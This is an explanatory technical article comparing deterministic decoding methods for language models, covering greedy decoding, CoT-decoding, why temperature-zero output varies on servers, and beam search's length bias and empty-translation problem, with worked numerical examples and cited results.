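# Deterministic decoding in large language models: greedy, beam, diverse beam, contrastive and DoLa-style methods compared

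## What does a decoding method do?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding turns those lists into text. In the simplest case, a decoding method picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special end token or the text reaches a set length. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines decoding as any procedure that turns a trained model's predictions into a sequence, and distinguishes it from training and prompt writing.

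Deterministic decoding picks tokens by a fixed rule rather than at random, so the same model and prompt should give the same text. Researchers used greedy decoding and beam search in machine translation well before there were chatbots built on large language models. Diverse beam search, contrastive search, contrastive decoding and DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) came later, each to fix a particular fault such as repetition, near-identical outputs or false statements. None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone who can run the model can switch methods without retraining it, which is much of their appeal.

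### From logits to probabilities

Inside the model, each token of the text becomes a vector, and a stack of layers transforms the vectors one layer after another. As Roitman (2026) sets out in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an output head then multiplies the last layer's vector by a large matrix, which gives one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

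P(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u))

Here s(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 28.5, gives probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because only the gaps between scores matter. No token gets a probability of exactly zero, however absurd it would be in context. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the absurd ones can add up to a noticeable share of the total probability.

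### The probability of a whole text

A model of this kind never scores a text in one go. It scores each token given everything before it, and the probability of the whole text y after a prompt x is the product of those next-token probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the prompt is "The cat" and the continuation is "slept all day", with one token per word. If the model gives "slept" a probability of 0.1, "all" a probability of 0.4 after "slept", and "day" a probability of 0.5 after "slept all", then the whole continuation has probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02.

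Products like this shrink fast. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A standard 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the product to zero and long texts can no longer be ranked. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The natural logarithms of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 are −2.303, −0.916 and −0.693, and their sum, −3.912, is the logarithm of 0.02. For the two hundred tokens the sum is −138.6, which a 32-bit number can easily hold. The ranking of texts stays the same because the logarithm rises whenever the probability rises. It will matter for beam search that another token can only lower a text's total or leave it unchanged, since a log-probability is never above zero.

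Comparing these totals could, in principle, identify the single most probable text, known as the mode, but there are far too many possible texts to check them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size Llama 2 uses, allows about 33 trillion texts of just three tokens.

### Score and search

A decoding method needs a score to maximise and a way to search for text that scores highly. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) defines decoding as maximising a score, and treats greedy decoding and beam search as approximate ways of finding the most probable text.

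Contrastive decoding shows most clearly that the choice of score is separate from the choice of search procedure. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) argued that probability was the wrong thing to maximise in open-ended writing. They instead used the difference between a large model's log-probability and a small model's as the score, and ran ordinary beam search on it.

| Method | What it tries to make large | How it searches |
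|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The model's own probability | Takes the best next token and keeps one text |
| Beam search | The model's own probability | Keeps several partial texts at each step |
| Diverse beam search | The model's own probability, less a penalty for similarity between groups | Splits the beam into groups |
| Contrastive search | Probability, less a penalty for resembling earlier tokens | Compares a few top candidates and keeps one text |
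| Contrastive decoding | A strong model's log-probability minus a weak model's | Beam search, in the original version |
| DoLa | The final layer's log-probability minus an earlier layer's | Usually takes the best next token |

Contrastive search and contrastive decoding have little in common besides the word "contrastive". Contrastive search uses one model and compares a candidate token with the text already written, while contrastive decoding compares the probabilities two models assign to the same token. DoLa is related to contrastive decoding.

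Diverse beam search doesn't quite fit the grid. Its penalty depends on what the other groups have already picked, so the score changes during the search and the two columns are not fully independent. It still belongs with greedy and beam search because it starts from the model's probability and would reduce to separate beam searches if the penalty were zero.

### Sampling, the usual alternative

Most chatbots use sampling rather than any of these six methods. They draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the top tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly. In the three-token example, token a has a 70.5% chance at temperature 1, 87.9% at temperature 0.5 and 54.7% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability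 approaches 100% and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Two common variants exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

There is a tidy way to see greedy decoding and temperature as one family. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues suppose that at each step the decoder first chooses a distribution q over the tokens, and that it chooses q to maximise

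Σ q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q)

The first term is the average score under q. The second, Ω, is a penalty on the shape of q, with weight λ. If λ is zero, the best q puts all its probability on the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. Now let Ω be the sum of q(v) log q(v), which is largest when q is most concentrated. At the optimum, s(v) − λ(log q(v) + 1) must have the same value for every token. Solving for q gives q(v) proportional to exp(s(v)/λ), which is softmax with temperature λ. In a later paper from the same group, *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026) say that deterministic and random decoding differ only in the last step, when the decoder either takes the top token of q or samples from q.

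This account covers one step at a time, so it leaves out the distinctive feature of beam search, which is that it compares partial texts across steps. The table still needs a search column for this reason. Welleck and colleagues also make an exception for beam search when they describe sampling methods as adjustments to the next-token distribution.

Which methods a person can use also depends on how much access the model allows. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the broadest of the comparisons, reported that the strongest commercial models offered users only temperature and top-p settings. Contrastive search and DoLa need the model's internal vectors, and contrastive decoding needs full next-token scores from two models. This is one reason much of the testing uses models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama family.

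### Kinds of model and kinds of task

The same decoding method can behave quite differently on different models. A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with good responses, and then usually on human preferences. Roitman points out that the architecture and output head stay the same. In the first stage of tuning, only the response tokens count towards the training signal.

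Instruction tuning makes the next-token probabilities much sharper. Shi and colleagues measured this as entropy, which is zero when one token holds all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They generated text by plain sampling from the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and averaged the entropy over the next-token predictions. The average was 1.05 for the base model and 0.27 for the tuned one on school maths problems, 1.21 and 0.39 on short programming problems, and 2.37 and 0.52 on continuing news articles. When the top token already holds nearly all the probability, most decoding methods will pick it, so the choice of method matters less.

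A reasoning model is further trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain can run to thousands of tokens, so any fault with a small chance of occurring at each token is more likely to occur somewhere along the way. Shi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, none of which were reasoning models, so their findings may not carry over.

Tasks also differ in how many good outputs they allow. Closed-ended tasks such as arithmetic allow few, while open-ended tasks such as writing a story allow many. Shi and colleagues class coding, maths, commonsense questions, translation and summarisation as closed-ended, and continuations of books, news stories and Wikipedia articles as open-ended. Summarisation doesn't fit the closed-ended group neatly, since an article can have many good summaries. It behaves like a closed-ended task largely because the usual metric rewards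 overlap with a single reference summary.

### The measures

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems, with 1,319 in the test set. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the model reaches the right final answer, so one percentage point is about 13 problems. The smaller Llama models score near 15%, where the standard error from chance variation is about one point, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Shi and colleagues gave base models eight worked examples in the prompt and instruction-tuned models none, which makes it hard to compare the two directly.

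MAUVE scores open-ended writing by measuring how similar the distribution of a set of generated texts is to that of a set of human-written ones. A higher score means a closer match. It does not measure whether any single text is true.

FActScore checks a model's claims against retrieved reference material. In the version that Shi and colleagues used, the model writes biographies of 500 people, a pipeline splits each biography into small separate statements, and the score is the proportion of statements that the material supports. Making more claims doesn't in itself raise the score, so a cautious biography with few claims can do well.

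TruthfulQA comes from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), who wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its multiple-choice version does not ask the model to write anything. The tester feeds in ready-made true and false answers and records how probable the model finds each one. Three scores come out of this, and *CHAIR* (2025) defines them clearly:

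- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores above every false one.
- MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to the true answers.
- MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false one, averaged over questions.

Suppose a question has two true answers, with probabilities 0.30 (the best answer) and 0.10, and two false ones, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.15. MC1 is 1 because the best answer has a higher probability than both false ones. MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability, 0.40 out of 0.75, or 53%. MC3 is one half because only one of the two true answers ranks above both false ones. Papers describe MC3 differently, and *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) counts a question only if every true answer outranks every false one, which would give this question zero. The averaged version better fits the description by Chuang, Xie and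 colleagues (2023), who introduced DoLa, and is the safer reading of their results.

MC1 and MC3 depend only on the order of the answers, but MC2 also depends on how far apart their scores are. Doubling every log-probability in the example raises MC2 from 53% to 62% without changing the order. This is a weakness of MC2, because a method that replaces the model's score with one on a different scale can change the result without reordering any answers. *CHAIR* multiplies its own scores by 300 before computing MC2, and notes that the factor does not affect MC1 or MC3.

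TruthfulQA also has a generation mode, in which the model writes an answer of a sentence or two. Researchers often use other fine-tuned models to label whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative, as *No One Size Fits All* (2026) explains. These scores are not comparable with the multiple-choice scores.

FACTOR applies the multiple-choice idea to longer passages from news and Wikipedia. The model scores one true continuation of a passage and several false variants, and the benchmark measures how often the true one gets the highest score. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reports this as selection accuracy. Neither FACTOR nor multiple-choice TruthfulQA involves any search, because the candidate answers already exist. Greedy decoding and beam search would therefore get identical results on both, even if their written answers differed,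 and only a method that changes the score can do better or worse.

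## How does greedy decoding choose, and what does it miss?

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step:

yₜ = argmax P(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Argmax means the token v with the largest probability. Softmax doesn't change the order of the logits, so the program can skip it and pick the token with the largest logit. Generating a text of 200 tokens takes 200 runs of the model, the same as sampling one text of that length, and the program keeps only one partial text at a time.

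### A small tree

Suppose a text is two tokens long and its first token can be A, B or C. The table gives the model's probability for each first token and for the most likely token after it.

| First token | Its probability | Best second token | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.2000 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.2100 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |

Greedy decoding picks A, because 0.40 is the largest number in the first column, and returns a text with probability 0.20. This is the least probable of the three texts, and the most probable one starts with C. A is a likely opening, but the probability after it is spread over several continuations, while almost all the probability after C goes to one. Greedy decoding can't take this into account at the first step, because the model has not yet run on any of the longer texts. At the second step, it compares only continuations of A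 and can't go back to C, so making the best choice at each step can still produce a poor result overall.

A greedy choice is sometimes safe, because a text can never be more probable than its first token. If A's best continuation had a probability of 0.90, the greedy text would reach 0.36, and nothing starting with B or C could beat it. Safe choices are more common when distributions are sharp, as they tend to be in instruction-tuned models, so greedy decoding should miss the mode less often on those models than on base models. Beam search reduces the risk of missing it by keeping several partial texts at each step.

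Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, but this matters only if more probable text is better, which is far from certain. A more important problem on reasoning tasks is that the first token it chooses may commit the model to answering without working through the steps.

### When the first token decides whether the model reasons

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave models a question followed by "A:", with no request for reasoning. They took the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily. The text from the top-ranked token, which is the ordinary greedy output, usually went straight to an answer, but some of the others worked through the problem. One question asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. The greedy output from Google's PaLM-2 Large was "$60.00", while the text from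 the tenth-ranked token calculated the correct answer, $64.

The method, which they call CoT-decoding (CoT stands for chain of thought), then has to pick one text out of ten. Wang and Zhou score each text by how decisively the model produces the tokens of its final answer:

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two candidates at that position. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 for the first token and 0.70 and 0.20 for the second. The gaps are 0.85 and 0.50, so Δ is their average, 0.675. In the glasses example, the greedy answer had a Δ of 0.029 and the worked answer had a Δ of 0.994.

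Accuracy depends heavily on the score used to choose among the ten texts. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large got 44% right with greedy decoding. Picking the most probable of the ten texts lowered that to 37%, while picking the one with the highest Δ raised it to 72%. The ten texts often included a correct answer that the model did not rate as most probable.

On the full GSM8K test set, the results for two base models were as follows.

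| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, bare question | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| CoT-decoding, bare question | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Greedy, with an instruction to reason step by step | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| CoT-decoding with that instruction | 40.2% | 78.6% |

Generating ten texts takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and part of the gain could come from having more attempts. Wang and Zhou checked this by sampling ten answers to the bare question and taking the most common one, which reached only 12.9% and 40.6%. Random sampling seldom changed the first token enough to move the model away from answering directly. On PaLM-2 Large, a one-line instruction helped more than CoT-decoding and used a tenth of the compute. The experiment is more useful as evidence of what greedy decoding misses in a base model than as a method for using one. The models found correct chains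 when the solution took one or two steps but had difficulty when it took three or more.

In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reran CoT-decoding and confirmed the gains on GSM8K, where scores rose from 10.5% to 21.9% on Mistral-7B, 11.6% to 25.4% on Gemma-7B and 17.9% to 36.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. On yes-or-no questions about sports, only Gemma improved by more than a point. On SQuAD, a reading test with free-form answers, a version adapted to such answers did much worse than greedy decoding, with Llama falling from 60.6% to 40.9%. The Δ score needs the answer to be clearly marked, as it is in arithmetic but not in ordinary prose. Luo and colleagues also found that the top few first tokens often lead to the same mistake. As part of a new method, they tried skipping down the ranking (first, second, third, fifth, eighth and so on). The new method beat CoT-decoding on GSM8K with Llama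 but lost to it with Mistral and Gemma.

The problem that Wang and Zhou found has largely disappeared in newer models, whose greedy output is often already a chain of thought. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models from five families. With no instruction about showing working, nearly every GSM8K answer ran past 16 tokens. Even when the models were told to give only the final answer, 43% of answers ran past 16 tokens, and about three in five of those contained a real reasoning step.

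The first token still affects what follows, though. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) studied reasoning models on GSM8K, where most chains started with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". It reports that chains starting with "Okay" or "Alright" ran substantially longer, even when the experimenters forced the opening word.

Greedy decoding can also miss plain facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took trivia questions that 16 open models had answered wrongly under greedy decoding, supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue greedily. Among answers of two or more tokens, this fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of that gain comes from the hint itself, since a first token can give away much of a name. But the hint worked about two-thirds of the time when the right token had been the model's second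 to fifth choice, and less than a third of the time when it had ranked below the top thousand, which suggests that the models were close to producing many of the answers unaided. Recovering those answers without already knowing them is harder, and a search over possible first characters gained little.

The first token is not always the best place to branch. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that branching in the first two-fifths of a 2,048-token stretch of greedy text often hurt accuracy. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows forks in the middle of a sentence. In one GSM8K solution, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends", greedily added a comma, and then left the birthday host out of the count. Choosing a lower-ranked token, "invited", instead of the comma led to the right total. This is one of three hand-picked cases, so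 it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### One greedy answer or many sampled ones

Greedy decoding remains a common default for evaluation, and Wang and colleagues note that Google used it in its Gemini report. The reasons are mostly practical, since it needs only one run per question and no random seed or choice of temperature. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) adds another reason. Some training methods merely sharpen a model's probabilities, which works like lowering the temperature and can raise the model's score when testers sample at a fixed setting. Sharpening does not change which token is most probable, so it cannot inflate a greedy score.

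*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the score of one greedy answer per question with the average score of 16 to 128 sampled answers, on seven benchmarks. The table shows results for three of the models on GSM8K, HumanEval (164 programming problems) and AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares open-ended responses with a baseline's.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy / sampled | HumanEval, greedy / sampled | AlpacaEval 2, greedy / sampled |
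|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most benchmarks, by a wide margin in code, but sampling was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2. The choice of decoding method could also change which model ranked higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B scored slightly higher than Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

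However, Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, so any token in the vocabulary could be chosen at every step, and one bad token can break a program. Most people who sample code or maths use lower settings. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 at several temperatures on a task of putting tree-structured expressions into words and then recovering them. Accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Much of greedy decoding's lead in Song and colleagues' table may therefore be due to the high sampling temperature.

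Their showcase example is also weaker than it looks, because the greedy answer is correct but the reasoning behind it is wrong. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost passes $10 per class. Qwen2-7B's sampled answers were wrong 89% of the time, while its greedy answer, 4, was correct. But the greedy text reached 4 by subtracting the $6 price of a class from 10. This gives the right number only because $60 also happens to cover six classes at $10 each. On a benchmark that checks only final answers, the response would still get full credit.

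Small reasoning and maths models, however, do better with sampling than with greedy decoding. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports 61.7% for greedy decoding against 73.3% at temperature 0.6 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 12.7% against 31.5% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, because greedy chains often loop or hit the length limit. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) notes that the developers of the Qwen models recommend temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for this reason. Heavy compression also seems to make a model more fragile under greedy decoding. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight scored 60.6% with greedy decoding and 65.0% at temperature 0.6.

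Stronger models seem less sensitive to temperature. *3DCodeBench* (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 models write code for 3D objects, and the quality of Flash's and Pro's output was indistinguishable at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1.0. Greedy decoding could still use many tokens, as the smaller Flash Lite used about 63,000 thinking tokens per object at temperature 0. A single greedy run is therefore a questionable default for a reasoning model, and its developers' recommended setting is a fairer test.

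### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, yet on real servers the same prompt often produces different text, partly because of rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

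Greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt, mainly because the server's batch size varies. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor (GPU), split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's logits therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because greedy decoding never uses it. Another common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects this for ordinary text generation, because a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time.

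Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs of the same prompt. One gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, where the lead is only 0.01 percentage points, and every later prediction then depends on the word it picked.

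Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

That difference is harmless, but the effects can be larger over a long chain of thought. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on twelve setups with different GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes. They used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the generated text differed between setups for over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with only 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. In BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across setups was about one point on MATH500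 and 9.15 points on AIME 2024, where 9.15 points is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems.

Server load alone can change scores on easier problems. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that it changed the answers from SGLang, a popular program for serving models, on 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Some of those changes will cancel out, but in the worst case they would move the score by 2.5 points, which is as large as many of the gaps that papers report between decoding methods.

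Computing everything in FP32 nearly removes the problem but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the kernels to add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman texts were then identical, but a speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26.

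LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted those kernels. The main objection since then has been that they slow inference. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput when a single request in a batch needed deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches to a fixed shape. Xin and colleagues also keep fast kernels and stop the server from switching between them as the load changes. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM.

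Answers can also diverge when batch size stays the same. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and studied divergence that arises because the server sometimes reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same opening and sometimes recomputes it. For model comparisons, Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

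## Does beam search find better text or only likelier text?

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, so a poor first token does less damage than under greedy decoding. The beam width is the number of texts kept, and a width of 1 gives greedy decoding. Wider beams usually find more probable text. In machine translation, where most of the evidence comes from, they can also produce much worse text, so the most probable text may not be worth looking for.

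### Expand, score, prune, stop

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (NMT is neural machine translation), set out the standard algorithm. It starts from an empty text and repeats four steps:

1. **Expand.** Add every token in the vocabulary to every unfinished text in the beam. With a width of 5 and 32,000 tokens, this makes 160,000 candidates. Texts that already end in the end token stay as they are.
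2. **Score.** Add the new token's log-probability to the text's running total.
3. **Prune.** Keep the candidates with the highest totals, up to the beam width, and drop the rest.
4. **Stop** if the best text in the beam is finished. Nothing else in the beam can overtake it, because another token never raises a total.

Beam search runs the model on every text in the beam, so a beam width of 5 takes roughly five times the computation of greedy decoding, although a GPU can process the five texts together.

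In the small tree from the previous section, the first tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Greedy decoding follows A and ends with a text of probability 0.20. At width 2, beam search keeps A and B and drops C. The best continuation of A reaches 0.20 and the best continuation of B reaches 0.21, so beam search returns the text starting with B. This text is more likely than the greedy one, but the most likely text in the tree starts with C and has a probability of 0.2375. Beam search finds it only at width 3. It prunes using only the probability so far, so at width 2 it drops C before scoring its 0.95 continuation.

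No practical beam width guarantees finding the most probable text for every model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that this search problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every model would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and constructs a model that generates m random bits, one per variable. If the bits make the formula true, the model ends the text there. Otherwise, it adds one more random bit before ending. Texts that satisfy the formula therefore have probability 2⁻ᵐ and all others have half that, so finding the most probable text would show whether the formula has a solution. This is a worst-case result, and real models can be much easier to search.

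### The bias towards short texts

Every extra token lowers a text's total log-probability, so a search for the highest total favours short texts. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, gives a German example. Greedy decoding produces "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat der Tory" ("Her husband is a former Tory councillor"), while a wide beam finds a version that stops at "Stadtrat" (councillor). The shorter sentence has a better score but leaves out his party.

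The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|:

score(y) = log P(y | x) / |y|

Suppose a clipped translation has 5 tokens and a log-probability of −4, and a fuller one has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −5. The clipped one has the higher total, but dividing by token count gives −0.80 for the clipped translation and −0.50 for the fuller one, so the fuller one scores higher.

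*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) uses a gentler correction, dividing by

((5 + |y|) / 6)^α

where α sets the strength and zero turns the correction off. With α at 0.6, the example's scores become −2.94 and −2.89, so the fuller translation only just wins. If its log-probability were −6, plain division would still favour it, but Google's formula would pick the clipped one. Together with a second term that encourages the translation to cover the whole source sentence, the correction raised Google's BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

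A third option adds a fixed reward γ for every token. In the first example, any γ above 0.2 changes which text scores higher. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) point out that this reward is easy to apply to partial texts. They also argue that all three corrections change the model, although researchers often present them as changes to the search.

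Length-normalised scores can rise as a text grows, so it is no longer safe to stop when the highest-scoring text in the beam is finished, because a longer one could still score higher. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that a better stopping rule alone improved length-normalised beam search by 0.9 BLEU.

### Better search, worse translations

In older statistical translation systems, a wider beam gave more probable translations and usually better ones, with diminishing returns. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) varied the beam width in the University of Edinburgh's 2016 neural systems for eight language pairs, and in almost every case quality rose to a peak and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing each translation's score by its length raised peak quality for five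 of the eight pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell beyond that. The decline occurred mainly because wider beams gave shorter translations.

A modest beam helps. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports that a well-tuned beam consistently gains more than one BLEU point over greedy decoding. Large widths can severely reduce quality. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) translated 1,000 sentences from English to French and got a BLEU of 36.4 at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) notes that Cohen and Beck saw the same decline in image captioning and summarisation.

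Stahlberg and Byrne found the mode itself, the translation with the highest probability under the model. Their method first runs beam search and records the log-probability of the result. It then explores the tree of possible translations one branch at a time and abandons a branch as soon as its log-probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. This never discards the mode, because adding words to a translation cannot raise its log-probability. They ran the method on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set, using a standard Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

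| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, and almost always for source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty, with only the end token. A larger and better Transformer gave the highest probability to the empty translation less often, on 25.8% of sentences. Beam search got good scores partly because it so often missed the most probable translation. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed it on 53.6% of sentences.

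An empty translation can be the most probable output even when its probability is low. *MAP's not dead yet* (MAP decoding searches for the most probable output) gives the example of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023). The empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. The model was nearly certain to write something, but its probability was spread over so many possible sentences that each was less probable than the empty one. A narrow beam drops the empty translation in the first round because many other first tokens are more probable than the end token. A very wide beam keeps it until the longer texts have become less probable.

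Length seems to account for most of the damage. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the exact search with extra conditions on about half of the test set, where beam search at width 10 scored 37.0. Exact search scored 27.2 with no conditions, 37.0 when each translation had to be as long as the beam's, and 37.9 when it had to be as long as the reference. When they divided the model's scores by length, exact search reached 36.4 and beam search 36.3. They stress that exact search was still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search and conclude that normalisation leaves the underlying fault in the model. That conclusion is fair, but normalisation did recover most of the loss. Banning very short translations worked less well. When they required translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source.

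### Why the most probable text can be bad

One explanation is that the model's probabilities are wrong. Stahlberg and Byrne take this view because a good translation model should not give an empty output a higher probability than every translation. Murray and Chiang attribute the problem to models assigning probability one token at a time, which makes it hard to determine early on how much probability longer continuations should get.

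Training data can also lead a model to assign high probability to bad output. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott and colleagues (2018) studied training examples whose "translation" was just a copy of the source sentence. A model trained on such data rarely starts to copy, but once it does, each further token is easy to predict, so the whole copy gets a high probability. Wider beams find more of these copies. In English–French translation, copies rose from 2.6% of outputs at width 1 to 3.5% at width 20. This increase is too small to explain a collapse like the one at width 500, but it shows the same mechanism affecting outputs of normal length.

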